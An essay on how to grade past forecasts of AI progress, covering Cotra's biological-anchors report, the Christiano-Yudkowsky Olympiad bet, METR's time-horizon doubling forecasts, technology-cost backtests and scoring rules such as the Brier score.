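Ajeya Cotra's far more ambitious report on "biological anchors", also from 2020, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, mostly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated how soon developers would be able to train one as companies bought more computing power and better methods got more out of each calculation. Her median date for AI that would transform the world was in the early 2050s.

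Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using John Crox's 2025 check of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra came close on how fast companies' spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the huge data centres of the 2020s. She did not account for companies letting training runs go on for longer. Her large mistake was expecting training methods to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates the real figure at about 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

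Cotra and Davidson expected computing power, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap arose because the efficiency of methods improved faster than they expected.

Cotra's main source had found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers were aiming directly at that test, and nobody could yet aim directly at an AI that would transform the world. Extending the trend unchanged would have roughly doubled her rate, which would have been more accurate but still far too low. The trend came from only six image-recognition models, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks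 than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had said that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

AI of the kind she described has not arrived, so we can't yet check Astral Codex Ten's claim that her conclusion was twenty years too late. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, which agrees with what many forecasters now think. That agreement is a weak test, because those forecasters could also be wrong. We can fairly say that one input was badly off, and that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

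### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano's one clear disagreement about the next few years was over the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest gives high school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of contestants win gold.

In late 2021 Christiano first said an AI was significantly more than five years away from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave it about a 1% chance by 2024, and then less than 4% by the end of 2025. He raised the latter to 8% after checking ten past contests and finding that four solved problems had been enough for gold in some years. Metaculus forecasters also gave about an 8% chance of success by 2025, with a median date of 2039. When Yudkowsky heard the Metaculus figure, he doubled it and said his own probability was at least 16%.

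Christiano set the terms of the bet in February 2022 in a post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points on the Olympiad problems, enough for silver. They took two to three days, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. A year later a version of its Gemini model scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the model worked in ordinary language and within the time limit, and that the Olympiad's coordinators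 marked its proofs. OpenAI claimed the same score for an unreleased model. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes this as an internal test that three former medallists marked.

Before the contest, Christiano had listed his conditions for conceding in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the betting site Manifold. The AI had to get enough problems completely right. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

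Google's result satisfies the conditions about marks and time. The coordinators did not examine the system, so only Google could confirm that it had made no forbidden adjustments, but Christiano had said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest. Yudkowsky had talked of the end of 2025 and Christiano of the July contest, so they might have disagreed about whether a gold in the autumn counted. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. He was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem, since neither company's model solved problem 6, which was the hardest under his rule.

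Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win shifts the odds towards Yudkowsky by only a factor of two. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's view about 67%, and one who favoured Christiano by ten to one should still favour him by five to one. If no AI had won, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had worked this out in advance and said a win would be worth one "bit" of credit, or a factor of two.

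Both men had thought the event unlikely. One commenter under Christiano's post had given it 30%, which earned a better score than either of them. Another thought that even a two-to-one update was too large, because neither man had put much effort into his estimate. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Comparing the two estimates is evidence about the two theories of AI progress only if the estimates came from those theories.

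Christiano wrote that automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and little investment, so his arguments about crowded industries barely applied to it. Even so, he said that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Those changes multiply the odds by 2.3 and 2. He also said that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years the forecast covered and failed on the hardest problems, which is what happened.

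The 2025 IMO also had an unusual mix of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were all easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and only one other contest since 2000 had so many at that level. The sixth was among the three hardest in the same period. The models might not have won gold on a more typical exam, which would have had two hard problems of the usual kind. Epoch AI thought the models' reliability was the impressive part, since they submitted a single answer to each problem and made no logical mistakes in the five they solved.

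Christiano had allowed for an easy year when he raised his estimate to 8%, so this kind of luck does not invalidate the bet. But he was thinking mainly of conventional theorem provers that might narrowly win gold in such a year, and both winning systems were language models.

Christiano later said that most of his move from under 4% to 8% had nothing to do with AI, because he made it within a week just by looking at old problems. He also said that public progress in mathematics over the next four years was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He did not publish a full range of expectations in 2021, so nobody can check that figure the way they can check the 8%.

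### Why dates for AGI move when the trend does not

The median forecast for an Olympiad gold moved much more than these probabilities might suggest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes figures that put the median at 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The 14-year drop between the first two forecasts came as the best MATH score rose from 7% to 50%. The median moved earlier every time, but that alone doesn't show that forecasters were slow to learn, because we now know that the gold came in 2025, and any series that starts at 2043 and ends there has to come down.

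Forecast dates have moved less consistently for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). In 2023 and 2024 most well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025 the Metaculus community moved its date later, and so did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, moved his earlier. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again, as did other prominent forecasters who updated at that time.

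Measured capabilities kept rising during the months when many people decided that AGI was further away. On METR's original tasks, the best 50% time horizon roughly tripled between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. It doubled about every 137 days, faster than the long-run trend.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because forecasters change their dates according to how events compare with what they expected. *AI 2027* had predicted even faster progress than occurred. The actual pace was 65% of its prediction, but still faster than someone who had simply extended METR's line would have expected.

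An AGI date also depends on how a person defines AGI, which no benchmark measures. Suppose someone expects AGI when the time horizon reaches one working month, then decides that AGI requires a working year, twelve times as long. That adds 3.6 doublings, which at 196 days each move the date almost two years later without any new information about AI. Definitions vary at least this much in practice. The survey for 2025 asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median of 2029 was for the full automation of programming.

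Forecast dates can move later even when nothing has happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 13% chance of AGI in each coming year, however long it has already taken. The chance that it fails to arrive within five years is 0.87⁵, or about 50%, so the median date is five years away. If AGI has not arrived after a year and the forecaster's view is unchanged, the median is still five years away, so the forecast date has moved one year later. A community forecast like Metaculus's can also shift when new people join, even if nobody has changed their mind.

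For these reasons, changes in people's AGI dates are poor evidence that capabilities progressed erratically, and a smooth capability chart doesn't show that people were foolish to keep changing their dates. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. But some forecasters with distant dates also expect benchmarks to rise quickly, and doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch AI describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. When the results came in, the people with later dates had forecast the benchmarks very slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

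## How to check an old prediction against the record

The forecast in METR's March 2025 time horizon paper is a good one to practise on because the original text survives, METR kept measuring new models on the same tasks, and the first results arrived within months. A fair check of this or any other forecast takes seven steps.

1. Find the original document and confirm its date. People's memories of a forecast drift towards the outcome, and their summaries of it can do the same.
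2. Keep the forecaster's own measure and terms. Someone who can change the measure after seeing the results can make almost any forecast look good or bad.
3. Rebuild the data as they stood on that date, because the forecaster couldn't have used later additions and corrections.
4. Make a naive forecast from those data. Without one, nobody can tell a bad forecaster from a hard question.
5. Score both forecasts by the same rule.
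6. Include forgotten forecasts as well as famous ones, since a forecast often becomes famous because of how it turned out.
7. Repeat the test from many start dates, because any single forecast can be lucky.

Moore's law shows how easily the terms of a forecast change. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, but people soon used his name for trends in computing speed, hard drives and much else. A reader commenting on Joel Becker's *Straight lines on graphs* quotes Moore as joking that his law had come to mean almost any semiconductor trend that forms a straight line on a log scale. A fair check of Moore's forecast would use only transistor counts.

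### What METR forecast in March 2025

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) originally reported a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. The paper now gives 207 days, and METR has added the word "Software" to its title. The paper's listing shows that METR submitted it on 18 March 2025 and revised it on 30 March.

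Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, on 24 November. The original doubling time of 212 days gives a forecast for that date of 59 × 2^(273/212), or about 144 minutes. The revised doubling time of 207 days gives 147 minutes, so the revision hardly matters here. METR measured 289 minutes, twice the forecast.

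A doubling time of four months, or 120 days, gives 285 minutes, which is almost exactly right. The main text of METR's March 2025 paper has no four-month rate, so this match does not show that METR had the answer then. The paper gives a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024, which leads to a forecast of 364 minutes, about a quarter too high.

Kwa and colleagues made the seven-month doubling time their headline result. They wrote that progress in 2024 and early 2025 "may be faster", but that the difference was hard to distinguish from noise, and that they had much less confidence in the recent trend because it rested on six models. Their central estimate for when AI would reach a horizon of one working month was late 2029. If the faster trend continued, they gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028.

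METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post announcing the paper of the same title, made a slightly bolder prediction. It mentioned reasons to think that recent trends might predict the future better than older ones, and said METR was fairly confident in a rate of "around 1-4 doublings per year". Starting from 59 minutes, that rate gives a range of 99 to 469 minutes in November 2025. The result fell within that range, but the range also covered most results that anyone expected.

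Praising METR now for the faster rate alone would be hindsight, because we know which of its two rates to quote only from the outcome. If Claude Opus 4.5 had managed 150 minutes, the long-run trend in the same paper would look accurate, and the warning about six models would seem justified. Judged fairly on this one result, METR's main forecast was too low by a factor of two, and METR had said this might happen.

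Some retellings already differ slightly from the original. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR enlarged its test in January 2026, describes the original report as suggesting a possible speed-up to one doubling every three to five months. The middle of that range is four months, but the original report's figures for 2024 were "about every three months" and 104 days. The post does mention the six data points. The difference is small and may be innocent, but it is in the direction hindsight bias would produce.

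Copies of a prediction published on the same day can differ. In its post, METR predicted that AI would independently do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under five years". A copy of the same summary on a discussion forum (West 2025, *METR*) reads "in under a decade". The deadline is either 2030 or 2035, so anyone who checks the forecast in 2031 will need to know about both versions.

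### The same forecasts from other dates

One result isn't enough to choose between METR's two rates. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes both rates' predictions, 2 hours 24 minutes and 6 hours 4 minutes.

A check of the 212-day forecast should use the model's 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, because METR based the forecast on results from those tasks. The same model scores 320 minutes on METR's larger test, which makes the forecast look slightly worse, but using that figure would combine a starting point from one test with a result from another. METR has kept both series on its website, so the original figure is still available.

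Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI released several leading models, including o3 on 16 April 2025, GPT-5 on 7 August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, the longest up to then. Using each of the five models to forecast the later ones gives ten forecasts at each rate. All figures are in minutes and come from the original tasks.

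| Starting model | Later model | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59) | o3 | 70 | 83 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59) | GPT-5 | 101 | 176 | 138 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 142 | 352 | 162 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 144 | 364 | 289 |
| o3 (94) | GPT-5 | 136 | 200 | 138 |
| o3 (94) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 191 | 399 | 162 |
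| o3 (94) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 194 | 413 | 289 |
| GPT-5 (138) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 194 | 276 | 162 |
| GPT-5 (138) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 197 | 285 | 289 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 165 | 167 | 289 |

How accurate a forecast looks depends on which models mark the start and end of the comparison. The slow rate looks nearly perfect from o3 to GPT-5, while the fast rate looks nearly perfect from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. But a comparison from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5, would have made the fast rate look far too high.

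Measuring the misses in doublings suits an exponential trend. A forecast of half the true value misses by one doubling. The 212-day forecasts missed by 0.45 doublings on average and the 104-day forecasts by 0.59. A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.07. So both of METR's rates were useful, and the slower one did better. But without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the averages would be 0.51 and 0.32, and the faster rate would do better. The ten rows contain only four new results, and four of the rows depend on the very uncertain measurement of Claude Opus 4.5.

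Later research gives a reason to distrust the faster rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of METR's larger test. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the rapid progress of 2024 was in that easier range, so a forecaster who knew this would have had a reason to expect a slower pace afterwards. Nobody knew it in March 2025, so it should inform new forecasts but not affect how the old one is graded.

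*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, plans a similar check. It would fit a trend only to models from before coding agents took off, then compare that trend with later models. The paper adds that this test can't validate the future path, which is true of any backtest.

### Data as people had them

Economists have long worked with changing records, because governments revise their figures for output and employment for years after first publishing them. In 2001 Dean Croushore and Tom Stark published a dataset that keeps the successive versions of American economic statistics separate, going back to 1965. A researcher can look up the figures the government reported in 1975 for the economy of 1974, and test a forecasting rule on those instead of today's figures.

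Companies revise their figures too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases no longer have the original numbers. An investment rule tested on those databases could look misleadingly good by avoiding Enron's shares in 2000 because of bad results that Enron had not yet admitted.

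AI researchers could avoid much of this by saving a dated copy of each chart and its data. If nobody did, a checker can sometimes rebuild the old dataset by removing every point published later and undoing the corrections. But if an early point was not on any chart at the time, removing it may leave too few points for a naive forecast, which would mean the forecaster had no trend to ignore.

### Backtests of technology costs

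The best precedents for testing trends in AI are studies of technology costs. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed rules on 62 technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. They fitted each rule to the data available at a series of past dates and compared its forecasts with the actual costs that followed.

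*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their main results. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was "not far behind". The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, at about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster the further ahead the forecasts went.

A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law was only slightly better. The two rules' forecasts were nearly always wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so two forecasts that agree are little more reassuring than one.

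Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simple rule to forecast a technology's cost. They took the logarithm of its cost in the latest year and, for each year ahead, added the average yearly change in that logarithm over the previous five years. They applied the rule to 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, starting from every year with enough earlier data. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

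They also worked out how large the errors should be. If the yearly changes vary randomly around a constant rate, the average squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used and τ is the number of years ahead. The error is in units of the estimated year-to-year noise. The term τ is there because surprises accumulate. The term τ²/m is there because the forecaster has only estimated the rate of progress, and an error in the rate does its damage again every year. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate the noise as well.

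A typical error ten years ahead is five times as large as one a year ahead when the forecast uses five past changes, but only 3.6 times as large when it uses 30. The formula matched the real errors surprisingly well, and matched them better once Farmer and Lafond accounted for unusually good years tending to follow one another. Some trends had clearly broken at some point, but not so badly or so often that extrapolation became useless.

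This is good evidence for Christiano's general view, but the technologies were chosen with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, judging by each one's full record. Those 13 included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. An energy planner in 1970 didn't know to leave out nuclear power. For decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond's choice was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but their results don't show how well someone would have done if they had to pick those technologies in advance.

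A line that fits past data closely can still forecast badly. Several studies have found that error bars based on residuals, the gaps between the line and the past data, are too narrow. METR's interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time of AI time horizons is also limited, because it covers uncertainty about the past trend but not the chance that the trend would change. Even a doubling time of 171 days, the fastest in that interval, predicts a time horizon of only 178 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is shorter than the one METR measured.

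Like the forecasts in the table above, Farmer and Lafond's rule starts from the latest result rather than a fitted line. They found this more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts. The choice matters a lot for METR because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the long-run line. A line that doubles every 212 days and reaches a one-month horizon in the last quarter of 2029 would be at only about 75 to 100 minutes in November 2025. A checker should choose the starting point before seeing the results, because starting from the line makes METR look worse than starting from the latest model does.

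### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts that give the probability of an event are usually graded with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the question of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Yudkowsky's 16% scores (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71, Christiano's 8% scores 0.85, and the commenter's 30% scores 0.49. If no AI had won, the order would have been reversed, with Christiano at 0.01, Yudkowsky at 0.03 and the commenter at 0.09.

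The Brier score for several questions is the average of their individual scores. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five possible jumps in AI progress a 20% chance, and one of them happens. Her score is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5, or 0.16. Someone who was certain that none would happen scores 0.20, and someone who answered 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate under the Brier score, because they score best on average by stating the probability they believe. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% lacks this advantage, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer.

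Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who knows only how often a kind of event happens will average 0.25 if it happens half the time and 0.0475 if it happens 5% of the time, with no more skill in the second case. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. The only fair comparison is with a naive forecast on the same questions.

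The choice of scoring rule matters for the dispute about sudden jumps, which is mostly about small probabilities. If a jump happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a Brier score of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% has 0.998 (lower is better). The scores are almost the same, though the first forecaster thought the jump ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more clearly, at −4.6 and −6.9 (higher is better). But a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a score of negative infinity, which no other forecasts can offset.

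Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can mislead when it is the only measure used. Paleka and colleagues describe 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help us tell who is more likely to be chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but her forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

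### Forecasts nobody remembers

Some forecasters may be famous because they took a gamble that paid off. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right. The easiest way to do this is to bet heavily on one thing that affects many questions. In AI, that might be whether progress is about to speed up. Someone who was certain at the start of 2025 that it would speed up would have done well on several benchmarks and on company revenue, and might look highly skilled because of one guess. Testing the same person over several separate periods would show whether they had skill or were just lucky.

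The date of the check can also distort the sample. Suppose that forecasters in 2020 gave each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2040, and that eight have happened by 2026. The other 12 questions are still open because those milestones have until 2040 to happen. Anyone who grades only the settled questions will see that all eight milestones happened and conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious. But if exactly two more happen by 2040, half of the 20 will have happened, which matches the forecast.

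Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published tests of AI forecasters. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set were included because they had resolved early, and at least 10% of another set were trivial for anyone who knew that the answer was already known. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the check.

Searching old news for predictions has its own bias, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what failed to happen. It is better to choose a collection first, such as every answer to one survey or every question in one tournament, and then grade all of it. The Go players' forum polls are useful because they were not preserved for their accuracy.

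### Language models as judges

A language model trained on later text may not reliably estimate from the papers of 2019 how likely GPT-3's success looked at the time. Its training data includes many accounts of that success, along with explanations of why it was bound to happen. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that read central banks' statements. A model trained on the commentary of 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring from a 2021 statement that it would.

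Telling a model to ignore what happened may not help much, since the same instruction made little difference to Fischhoff's students. Hiding the later documents does not solve the problem either. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes information that leaks in through a model's input data from information already in its weights, which cleaning the input data cannot remove.

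Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but the dates are unreliable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and gave no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting. They admit that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October. They suggest allowing a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

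Search engines have a similar problem, which affects human historians too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became world-famous only with the pandemic. Some pages in such searches have the wrong date, and others may be old but rank highly because of what happened later. Someone who searches today for 2018 pages about language models may find the few writers who foresaw the importance of scale before the many who did not.

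A model trained only on older text would avoid some of this. *Reading or Remembering?* uses a family of models with fixed cutoff dates to test whether each does better on outcomes that its training text could have included. If it does, memory probably explains part of its success. The test needs a lot of data, though, because a single year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembers particular quarters.

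A model trained only on data from 2019 or earlier could read that year's papers and estimate the chances of hundreds of later results, including ones that everyone has forgotten. Its estimates would be a useful second baseline alongside the naive forecast. We could not learn from them what researchers believed in 2019, or what OpenAI knew and had not published. If the model failed to predict GPT-3, it might just be a weak model. The people who choose its questions and write its prompts would also still know the answers.

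### Where the record runs out

A large number of forecasts can rest on a small amount of evidence. Farmer and Lafond's 8,212 forecasts come from 53 technologies, 39 of which they classify as chemicals, and many of the forecasts overlap in time. AI has far fewer long trends, and several of the best-known charts plot the same models. Running a test from more starting dates makes the result less dependent on luck, but it doesn't increase the number of trends being tested.

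Most vague predictions can't be scored reliably. If "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, its Brier score when the event happens can be anything from 0.64 to 0.04. A checker can ask several people who don't know the outcome to turn the words into a number, and report the whole range. If the scores for that range include both good and bad ones, the prediction can't be graded.

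Many old forecasts have also disappeared, and some surviving pages have changed. Web archives help if they saved the page on the right day. Otherwise, failing to find a forecast is only weak evidence that nobody made it. Gwern asked for a 2018 prediction about model size, which Barnett couldn't supply. It might never have existed, or it might have been in a deleted post or an internal OpenAI memo.
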